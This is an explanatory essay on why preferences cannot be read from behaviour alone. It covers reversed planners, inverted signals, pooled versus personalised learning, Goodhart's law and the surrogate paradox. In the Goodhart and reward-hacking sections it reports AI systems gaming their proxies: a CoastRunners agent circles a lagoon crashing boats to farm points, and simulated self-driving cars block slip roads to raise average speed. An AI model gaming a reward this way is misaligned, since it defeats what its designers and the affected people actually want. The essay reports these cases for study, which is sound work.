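Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't reveal which way a preference points. Many models assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, with the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × value). The number β (beta) is the rationality coefficient, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. She picks tea 88% of the time with either the values in the first row and a β of 1 or the values in the second row and a β of −1.

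A false belief can lead someone to consistently choose what she doesn't want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think she is ahead because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he is ahead because of his confidence. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is sensible under either explanation, given what Alice believes.

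### More observation does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the machine has the right model of how people choose. Paying someone a bonus for entering a room and taking it back when they leave, with an adjustment for the delay, doesn't change where they want to go. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of behavioural data can distinguish rewards that differ only by such bonuses. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that observing the person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices.

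Observing behaviour in other environments doesn't resolve the reversal, because the negative planner with the opposite reward produces the same behaviour as the original in every environment. If we watched the woman choose drinks in a hundred other cafés, the first two rows of the table would still fit her choices equally well.

A machine that can't rule out either row can limit the damage, but not by much. If it always brings tea, the woman may be 2 points worse off than she could have been. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 point on average whichever row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, without any assumption about the reward, no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing whatever does best under the least favourable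 reward that fits the data. This is sensible when the candidate rewards are similar, but here it leads to the coin toss, which ignores all her past orders.

### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the simplicity of different explanations of the same behaviour. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation.

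*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take.

| Explanation | What the student wants | How the student acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | to finish on time | plans for the goal but underestimates the work |
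| Reversed | not to finish on time | acts as the same planner would for the opposite goal |
| Greedy | to do exactly what they did at each moment | does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| Indifferent | nothing | does the same things whatever the reward |

The reversed explanation needs the same program as the reasonable one plus two minus signs, so it is hardly any longer.

The greedy and indifferent explanations are probably shorter than the reasonable one. Any explanation has to reproduce the student's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does this. The greedy explanation adds a line to that program that defines whatever the student does as what the student wanted. A machine that accepted it would conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline. The indifferent explanation instead adds a line that sets the reward to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann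 call such explanations degenerate.

The reasonable explanation also has to separate what the student wanted from what went wrong, and specify the size of the error. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. One experiment used the last digits of each person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include such details for every bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the details don't simply follow from the behaviour.

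Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent explanation is still close to the simplest. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy explanation, and requiring only the reward to be simple favours the indifferent one.

### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

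1. A planner pursuing a reward and the negative planner pursuing the opposite reward produce the same behaviour.
2. Evidence that two explanations predict equally well cannot favour either of them.
3. Simplicity does not reliably pick out the right explanation, since the reversed one is about as simple and some degenerate ones are simpler.
4. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

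Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they define what counts as rational or which goals are plausible for a person. An example is "people usually choose what they like".

The first premise is algebra, so most objections concern the third. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct explanation and all the others take millions of symbols. But the designer would already need to know the correct explanation, so the assumption would just be built into the language.

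Even a small difference in length could matter, because under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's initial probability. Ten digits for the minus signs would make the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less likely. But the correct explanation isn't always the shorter one, because length depends on the programming language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward, and in a language with "minimise" built in, the explanation in which the woman takes the drink she values less could be shorter.

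A second objection is that nobody has proved the reasonable explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and by centuries of failure to find a simple theory of them. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The laws of physics are complicated too, and a physicist could also write a degenerate theory with one law that lists everything that ever happens. This is a good objection to the claim about degenerate explanations, but it doesn't affect the claim about the reversed explanation, which differs in length from the reasonable one by only a few symbols whether or not the conjecture is true.

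The comparison with physics also fails because a theory of someone's preferences has a different purpose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a forecaster uses. But it matters a great deal to someone choosing a drink for the woman. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* says that we work out preferences in order to satisfy them, and that predicting behaviour is a separate task.

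The most common-sense objection is that people's choices are not arbitrarily related to what they want. Someone who regularly chose what they hated would go hungry and get hurt, and nothing in psychology suggests that many people live this way. This objection is correct and rules out most reversals, but it is also a normative assumption, because it comes from general knowledge about people and not from the record of one person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wishes fairly well, and conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers an optimistic scenario in which a machine would need only a few of these assumptions.

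### Learning from people whose rationality is unknown

Shah and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by having a neural network learn the planner and the reward together. Simulated people walked through mazes in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, with or without random mistakes. The network observed 8,000 examples and inferred the rewards. The researchers then measured what share of the possible reward someone would collect by acting on those inferences.

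| What the network started with | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People plan well but make random mistakes | 79.7% |
| People plan nearly perfectly, adjusted to fit the data | 86.4% |
| The true rewards for 7,000 of the examples | 89.5% |
| No assumption about how well people plan | 2.6% |

The version that made no assumption about rationality inferred almost useless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. A designer who chose between the two by how well they predicted people would therefore pick the one that inferred worse rewards.

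These people were simulated, and all of them were trying to reach the good squares, so assuming they planned well was bound to help. The same assumption would have done harm if a simulated person had been avoiding the good squares.

Most later research assumes either the reward or how people decide, and infers the other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the reward as known, infers which features of a driving scene people overlook, and leaves inferring both together to later work. Other methods assume a model of how people decide and infer the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed model is wrong, such a method still produces a definite answer, but it may not be the reward the person was pursuing.

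Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so designers need to find out which errors a method can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But they also proved that, roughly, if raising the value of chocolate never makes a person switch to vanilla, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

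That guarantee is useful for people who behave nearly as the model predicts, but it is of little use for somebody whose behaviour means the opposite of what the model assumes. The model's error is then large, so the guarantee allows a large error too. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would determine the reward if the model were right, so they do not address the reversal.

An observer who misjudges which options a person noticed can infer the opposite of what that person prefers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case they analyse, the robot believes the person's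 choice was the worst one available and learns the opposite of the true reward.

A bias can also make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so the observer can't tell which reward they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. Irrational behaviour is therefore a problem mainly when the machine models it incorrectly.

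Tests in simulated grids in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggested that assuming slightly too little rationality is better than assuming too much. The demonstrators ranged from random to optimal, so none had the negative rationality coefficient that a reversal would require. Rawat and Rust conclude that relatively little work has been done on inferring rewards from people whose rationality is limited, and note that any method has to make strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

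### Signals have the same symmetry

A signal convention turns a person's satisfaction into a stare, a smile or a click, just as the planner turns rewards into choices. If the convention and the satisfaction are both reversed, the signal stays the same.

The table uses the invented figures from earlier to apply this to subject 3, who stared at Robovie II when it moved too fast. The formula starts from 75% of the time and adds or subtracts 15 percentage points.

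| Explanation | Satisfaction, slow | Satisfaction, fast | Share of time looking | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stares at what she dislikes | +1 | −1 | 75% − 15% × satisfaction | 60% | 90% |
| She stares at what she likes | −1 | +1 | 75% + 15% × satisfaction | 60% | 90% |

A perfect camera and a year of recordings would not separate these explanations.

The objection that people are not arbitrary planners is much weaker for signals than for choices. Somebody who keeps choosing food they hate suffers for it and has every reason to stop. Somebody who stares at what alarms them, or smiles when a web form rejects their answer, usually does themselves no harm, and the stare may even be useful. The reversed planner is a philosophical hypothetical, but inverted signals occur in ordinary volunteers, so designers can rely far less on common sense about people when interpreting signals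 than when interpreting choices.

The theorem concerns only behaviour, but evidence from inside a person's brain needs interpreting too. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest, and brains don't come with labelled parts.

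### What each anchor assumes

An anchor removes the symmetry by ruling out one of the two explanations in advance. The table compares the anchors from the earlier sections.

| Anchor | Example | What it assumes | For whom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback of known meaning | the reward and punishment keys in I-SABL | people use the keys as labelled | anyone who swaps the keys or never presses them |
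| Situations where the possible goals agree | the stem of the T-shaped world | the true goal is on the list, and a signal means the same everywhere | people who want something else, or whose signals change with the situation |
| Rare reward with a definitely negative signal | the dislike button in the recommender system | strong feelings are rare, and satisfied people never send the signal | enthusiasts, people who never complain, and people who send the signal when pleased |
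| Calibration session | brain signals recorded while the user judges moves towards a set goal | the person adopts the researchers' goal and signals the same way later | people whose signals change afterwards, and passers-by who won't stay for a session |
| Asking the person | a question about whether the robot is too fast | the person understands, knows the answer and gives it honestly | people who have no ready answer, are too polite to complain or cannot communicate |

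Labelled keys set the convention directly, so they need the least data. Calibration holds what the person wants constant for a while, so the machine can learn any convention, including an inverted one. It is the safest choice for a patient who will use the same device for months, but it is impractical in a museum.

In the T-shaped world, the program has no information about what the signals mean, so it relies on the assumption that each user signals consistently. That assumption is reasonable for these brain signals but not for gaze.

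Some anchors used elsewhere do not settle the direction of a preference. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which the researchers gave stopping a value of zero. The next chapter must then be worth more than zero to a reader who continues, if readers do what they prefer, but less than zero if they do the opposite. The zero fixes the scale's starting point, but its direction comes from the assumption that readers are rational.

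The same theorem applies to asking people what they prefer, because an answer is also behaviour. In principle, someone could say "too fast" whenever a robot was too slow. But people get corrected from childhood when they misuse common words, whereas hardly anyone gets corrected for what their stare means. Words are therefore a more reliable guide to preference than gaze, although a polite "it's fine" can still mislead.

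A question may also change what a person attends to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for extra demonstrations of particular task features. It uses one rationality setting for unprompted demonstrations and another for those it requests, on the grounds that people attend to different things in each case. Likewise, a robot that asks about speed should not assume that people watch it the same way afterwards.

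The theorem also suggests that a designer may need to ask only a few questions. If a person's convention is consistent, the recordings already show which situations the person treats differently, and only the direction of the preference is missing. One reliable answer to "was that too fast?" would supply it. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time. But if a person stares at fast movement out of alarm and at a nearby face out of interest, the designer would need to ask about speed and distance separately.

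## How a proxy that is right on average can harm a minority

A signal can correctly indicate what nine people in ten prefer and still lead a system to give the tenth person the worst option it has. Whether this happens depends partly on how the system learns. Pooled learning combines everyone's signals to choose one behaviour for all of them, while personalised learning uses each person's own signals to choose a behaviour for that person. Personalised learning can serve people worse than pooled learning when some of the signals are inverted, although designers usually expect it to serve them better.

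### Pooled and personalised learning compared

Suppose a robot can move at three speeds, and everyone's satisfaction is +1 when it moves slowly, 0 at medium speed and −1 when it moves fast. For 90% of people, the behavioural signal equals their satisfaction. For the other 10% it is the opposite, so they give a signal of −1 when the robot is slow and +1 when it is fast.

A pooled system averages everyone's signals for each speed. Slow movement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, medium scores 0 and fast scores −0.8, so the system moves slowly for everyone, which is what everyone wants. A personalised system picks the speed with the highest signal from each person, so it moves slowly for the 90% but fast for the 10%, who also want it to move slowly.

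| | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average satisfaction | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Satisfaction of people with ordinary signals | +1 | +1 |
| Satisfaction of people with inverted signals | +1 | −1 |

A company that compared the two systems by their average signal would see a 25% improvement and choose the personalised one. That choice would benefit nobody and would move a tenth of users from their best option to their worst.

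Pooling protected these users only because they were a minority. If more than half of people had inverted signals, the pooled system would move fast for everyone.

### When tastes differ too

Pooling can also do harm when people want different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot for which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Training on the average makes the chatbot direct with everybody. The paper adds that someone can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once, and then the chatbot suits them badly in every respect.

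Suppose, using the same numbers, that 40% of people like the robot to move fast as much as the rest like it to move slowly, and that 10% of each group have inverted signals. The pooled system still moves slowly for everyone, so average satisfaction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The personalised system satisfies the 90% with ordinary signals, whatever their tastes, and fails the other 10%, so the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the two tastes are exact opposites and both minorities are smaller than half, personalised learning does better whenever more people have the minority taste than have inverted signals.

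That rule is hard to apply because a person with inverted signals and the usual taste behaves exactly like a person with ordinary signals and the opposite taste. The table shows what happens in each case if a tenth of users react differently from the rest.

| Why a tenth of users react differently | Average signal, pooled → personalised | Average satisfaction, pooled → personalised |
|---|---|---|
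| Inverted signals | 0.8 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| Opposite tastes | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 1.0 |

The company's experiment would give the same result in both cases, although personalisation harms people in the first and helps them in the second. A cautious designer could use medium speed for the tenth of people who react differently. Average satisfaction would then be 0.9 in either case, which is lower than the right choice would give but higher than the wrong one would.

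### Why an average correlation misses the harm

Before using a signal as a reward, a careful team would check that it correlates with satisfaction. If they showed everyone in the first example the robot at all three speeds, they would find a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would consider excellent. That figure combines a correlation of +1 in nine people out of ten with a correlation of −1 in the tenth.

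A correlation of 0.8 could also mean that everyone's signal points the right way, with some random noise. The noise would average out as the system observed each person for longer, so personalisation would be safe. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these two situations we are in.

The lower the correlation between a signal and a preference, the larger the minority for whom the signal could mean the opposite. Kanda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between eye contact and liking for the first Robovie. That figure could arise if the signal were perfectly inverted for 21.5% of people and perfectly accurate for everyone else. The real pattern is surely less clear-cut, but the study collected only one overall rating from each student, so it could not rule out such a split.

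The team would need to calculate a separate correlation for each person, which takes several ratings per person and a measure of satisfaction other than the signal. They would also need a large enough panel. If one person in a hundred has an inverted signal, a panel of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such person, while a panel of 30 has a 26% chance.

### Goodhart's law and the boat race

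Most research on bad proxies concerns a different failure, Goodhart's law, in which the proxy works until someone tries hard to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

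The score was probably a reasonable guide to who was racing well among people who were trying to win the race. It stopped being one when the program found a strategy those people didn't use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | choosing a high proxy also chooses a high error | picking basketball players by height alone |
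| Extremal | the relationship changes at extreme values | a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm |
| Causal | someone changes the proxy without changing the goal | a teacher who raises pupils' marks |
| Adversarial | people with other aims exploit the proxy | breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example is from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the cobra story may be a legend.

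Regressional failure is the closest to an inverted signal, since in both cases the proxy equals the goal plus an error. But in regressional failure the error is unrelated to the goal. If the two vary equally, an option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy will be about 5 points above average on the goal, so choosing options with higher proxy scores still helps. For someone with an inverted signal, satisfaction falls by one point for each extra point of signal.

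*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a proxy too far achieves nothing, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Even the strong form usually has a period when raising the proxy helps. Subject 3, who stared at Robovie II when it moved too fast, had no such period because the formula misread her from the first trial.

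Optimisation then increases the harm, as the example of the three-speed robot shows. Suppose the robot uses the personalised rule for only some choices and picks a speed at random for the rest.

| Share of choices made by the rule | Ordinary signals | Inverted signals | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| All | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The boat's designers could see something was wrong by watching it race. Here the average keeps rising, so a designer who waited for it to fall would never have a reason to stop.

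### Goals that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it covers only some of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a feed whose designer cares equally about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The system's reward counts only the first two.

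Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, and variety and well-being at 6 each (invented figures), for a total value of 18. As the system raises the first two, it first uses spare attention and corrects an imbalance, and the total reaches 20 when all four stand at 5. But the system keeps raising revenue and engagement quality until they are about 7.1 each and the other two are at their minimum. If the minimum is 0, the total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

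Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when this kind of optimisation settles, everything the reward leaves out ends at its minimum. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, roughly when no achievable gain in one thing can make up for an unlimited loss of another and the things left out can fall far enough. Among other remedies, they suggest that the designer revise the reward at regular intervals.

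The model assumes that people always want more of whatever the reward counts. This is reasonable for variety or well-being, but by definition it excludes people for whom the signal means the opposite of preference. Revising the reward would help them only if the designer could see the harm, and the average signal hides it.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. To count as a proxy, a reward must be positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

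In one simulation, some of the cars on a motorway are self-driving, and the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Self-driving cars that optimise average speed learn to block the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone else waits to join it.

This definition does not cover the harm in the worked example. Suppose the base policy chooses speeds at random. Across all users, the correlation is 0.8, so the signal qualifies as a proxy, and average satisfaction rises from 0 to 0.8 under personalised learning, so no hacking has occurred. For a person with an inverted signal, the correlation is −1, so the signal was never a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues write that optimising the exact negative of the true reward is arguably not reward hacking, because nobody would have considered it a good proxy. That is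 sensible when a reward is wrong for everyone, but people can easily mistake a reward that is wrong for one user in ten for a good proxy.

Their remedy is to keep the optimised policy close to the base policy, and they prove that this limits the damage:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation, and D measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one's. For the personalised robot, r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.22 and D is 2. The true gain must therefore be at least 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.38 points. It is in fact 0.8 points, so the guarantee holds, even though satisfaction falls from 0 to −1 among the tenth of people for whom the signal means the opposite.

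Staying close to a base policy works well for the problem it addresses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, optimising the proxy without constraint lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000. Optimising it while staying close to the base policy raised the true reward to −47,600. Staying close to random behaviour would reduce the harm to people with inverted signals, but it would reduce everyone else's benefit in the same proportion.

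### Hidden context in preference data

Researchers in three fields have studied what happens when people differ in ways the data don't record, and each field has a check that designers could use.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model, such as who gave the feedback. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns from their feedback to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it seriously harms those who need the grant.

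In an invented example, 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant gains users an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if users report only which of two replies they prefer, 80% choose the one that doesn't mention it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method of learning from such comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This rule counts how many people prefer an option but largely ignores how much they care. They also prove that in general no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many people answer. Asking for ratings would help the low-income students in this example, but the researchers warn that it could give too much influence to people with the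 most extreme preferences.

These students' signals match their preferences, but the majority outvotes them. People with inverted signals who share the majority's tastes are better off being outvoted, because the majority then chooses what they want. Both groups appear in the data as a minority that disagrees.

The proposed check is a reward model that estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single one. A statistic called r² gives the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in value that the recorded information explains. The researchers tested the check on a collection in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. One version of the model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined r² showed that the two sets of ratings followed different standards.

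The same formula gives 0.64 for the signals in the worked example. It would also show that people disagree about slow and fast movement but not about medium speed. But it gives 0.64 whether the disagreeing tenth have inverted signals or opposite tastes, and random mistakes lower it too. A designer can therefore use the check to decide where to look for a minority, but would need other evidence to learn what that minority wants.

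A system can also use the range directly by choosing options that score well even near the bottom of it. In tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, this reduced how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher, from 25% to 13% of cases, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. In the worked example, the cautious rule would choose medium speed for everyone. This would protect the minority, a tenth of users, if their tastes were opposite, but if only their signals were inverted, everyone would lose a point with no benefit.

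### The surrogate paradox in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether patients live longer, so they measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with death from heart disease. Later trials found that patients who took the drug were significantly more likely to die of heart disease.

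This is the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen in three ways:

- The treatment also affects the outcome directly, for example through a side effect.
- Some other factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in different ones.

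A minority with inverted signals can produce the same paradox. Suppose a new arm movement makes no difference to 90% of people, but lowers the satisfaction of the inverted 10% by 1 point and so raises their signals by 1 point. Across everyone, the average signal rises by 0.1 and average satisfaction falls by 0.1, even though the signal correlated at 0.8 with satisfaction when the team tested it.

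A treatment can also improve the average outcome while harming some patients. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a common heart condition but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them. They also construct a case in which a treatment never worsens anybody's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anybody's outcome. The treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, yet it harms 23.5% of patients. Most established tests for a good surrogate do not rule out such cases.

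Even a perfect trial can't show how many patients a treatment harms, because each patient either receives it or doesn't. Suppose 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 47% of untreated ones. The treatment may have helped 3% and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 47%. Unlike such a trial, a robot can try both slow and fast movement with the same person on the same afternoon, but it has no trustworthy measure of how satisfied the person was each time.

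Shafie Khorassani and colleagues recommend using several completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome to estimate the probability that the two will move in the same direction in the next trial, separately for patients with different characteristics. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates the risk that they move in opposite directions in a new study that measures only the surrogate. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends this to several earlier studies, without assuming that the surrogate relates to the outcome in the new study exactly as it did before.

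A company could do something similar with its past experiments. If it had asked users how satisfied they were in twenty earlier tests, it could count how often the signal and the answers moved in opposite directions, and check whether this happened more among, for example, new users or older ones. This works only if people with inverted signals share a recorded characteristic, and they may not. In the hospital storeroom experiment, none of the five personality traits predicted which robot a person preferred.

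### Measurement invariance in psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Before researchers compare how people in two countries answer the same questions about loyalty, they need to know whether the answers mean the same thing in both. Psychologists call this equivalence in meaning measurement invariance.

The usual model is the formula from the first section with one extra term:

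answer = starting level + factor × trait + noise

Psychologists call the starting level the intercept and the factor the loading. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains the intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average amount of the trait, and the loading as the trait's effect on the answer. If we replace "answer" with "signal" and "trait" with "satisfaction", we get three levels of invariance for behavioural signals.

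| Level | What must be the same in each group | Who would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which signals reflect satisfaction | people with facial paralysis, whose smiles reflect nothing |
| Metric | also the loadings | reserved people, whose signals are weak, and people with inverted signals |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | people who click more on everything |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes metric invariance as the level at which what is being measured has essentially the same meaning in each group. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, which compared people in Poland and the United States, explains that metric invariance lets researchers compare correlations between groups, but that comparing averages requires scalar invariance. A machine that sees a bigger smile from a Polish user than from an American one can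 therefore infer little about who is happier unless the two groups' intercepts also match.

Researchers test for metric invariance by fitting the model twice, once with separate loadings for each group and once with the same loadings for all. If the version with shared loadings fits clearly worse, the loadings differ between groups. A designer could run this test on gaze, smiles and speech together.

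It has two weaknesses for finding inverted signals. First, researchers have to name the groups in advance, and no one has a record of which people stare at what they dislike. Second, it averages over everyone in a group. If a tenth of the people in one country had fully inverted signals, the country's loading would be 0.8 instead of 1, and the researchers would conclude that its people were slightly less expressive.

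The model also can't establish which direction means more satisfaction, since reversing a person's loadings and satisfaction together leaves the answers unchanged. Someone who inverts every signal will therefore look like a person with unusual tastes. Someone who inverts only one will stand out because that signal conflicts with the rest, as likes and hides did for the people who hid nearly every post on Facebook.

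### Health spending as a measure of need

A proxy can harm a group even when, for every member, it rises with the thing it stands for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's treatment and took a high cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs.

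Suppose, using invented figures, that patients qualify for help once their predicted spending reaches $10,000. If the health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on white patients and $800 on Black patients, a white patient qualifies at a need of 10 and a Black patient at 12.5. Black patients whose need falls between 10 and 12.5 do not get the help that equally ill white patients receive.

Sicker patients cost more in both groups, so the signal is not inverted for either. The software ranks patients correctly within each group and errs only when it compares patients across groups. A designer who knows the two rates can correct this error by rescaling, but rescaling would not help someone whose signal is inverted.

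The researchers found the problem by using a separate measure of illness to compare Black and white patients with the same score. A platform could check its feed in the same way, by taking posts with the same predicted value for different groups of users and asking each group how much they liked them. When a signal means the opposite for some people, the comparison has to be between individuals, because a group's average would hide the minority within it.

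### Reward models that allow for differences between users

Since 2025, many researchers have stopped assuming that one reward function fits everybody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, asks whether a system should aim for the highest average benefit, the benefit of particular groups, or the benefit of each person. That choice matters less if the system has misunderstood what benefits people. The new methods also make opposite assumptions about why people's feedback differs.

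Some work attributes differences in people's choices to taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of their choices, assuming that each person tends to choose whatever has the higher reward for them. The model can therefore learn that someone likes caveats when most people don't. But if a person tended to choose whatever had the lower reward for them, the model would learn the negative of their reward function and apply it to everything they saw afterwards.

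*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the difference to the signals. It assumes that everyone shares one reward function and gives each person a trust value, α. The chance that a person prefers one behaviour to another depends on α multiplied by the difference in reward. During training, α becomes positive for people whose feedback agrees with the shared reward, stays near zero for people who seem to answer at random, and becomes negative for people who consistently say the opposite. The system then reverses this last group's feedback and learns from it.

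This is close to what someone with an inverted signal needs. In the worked example, it would give the tenth of people with inverted signals a negative α and choose slow movement for everyone. It would also work better than simple pooling if 40% of people had inverted signals, because the average signal would be only 0.2 and noise could easily hide it.

Hosseini and colleagues point out that reversing the shared reward and every trust value at once would fit the feedback equally well. Their method chooses between the two directions by assuming that reliable people outnumber those who give reversed feedback. In simulations where that was true, it chose the right direction about 99% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes a similar approach, but lets the equivalent of α depend on information about the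 person.

The shared reward is also the main weakness. If the tenth liked fast movement, the system would treat their honest feedback as reversed and move slowly for them. The more consistently they objected, the more confident it would become in this mistake. The paper's term for people with a negative α is "adversarial", which fits someone who deliberately gives misleading feedback but not someone who prefers a fast robot.

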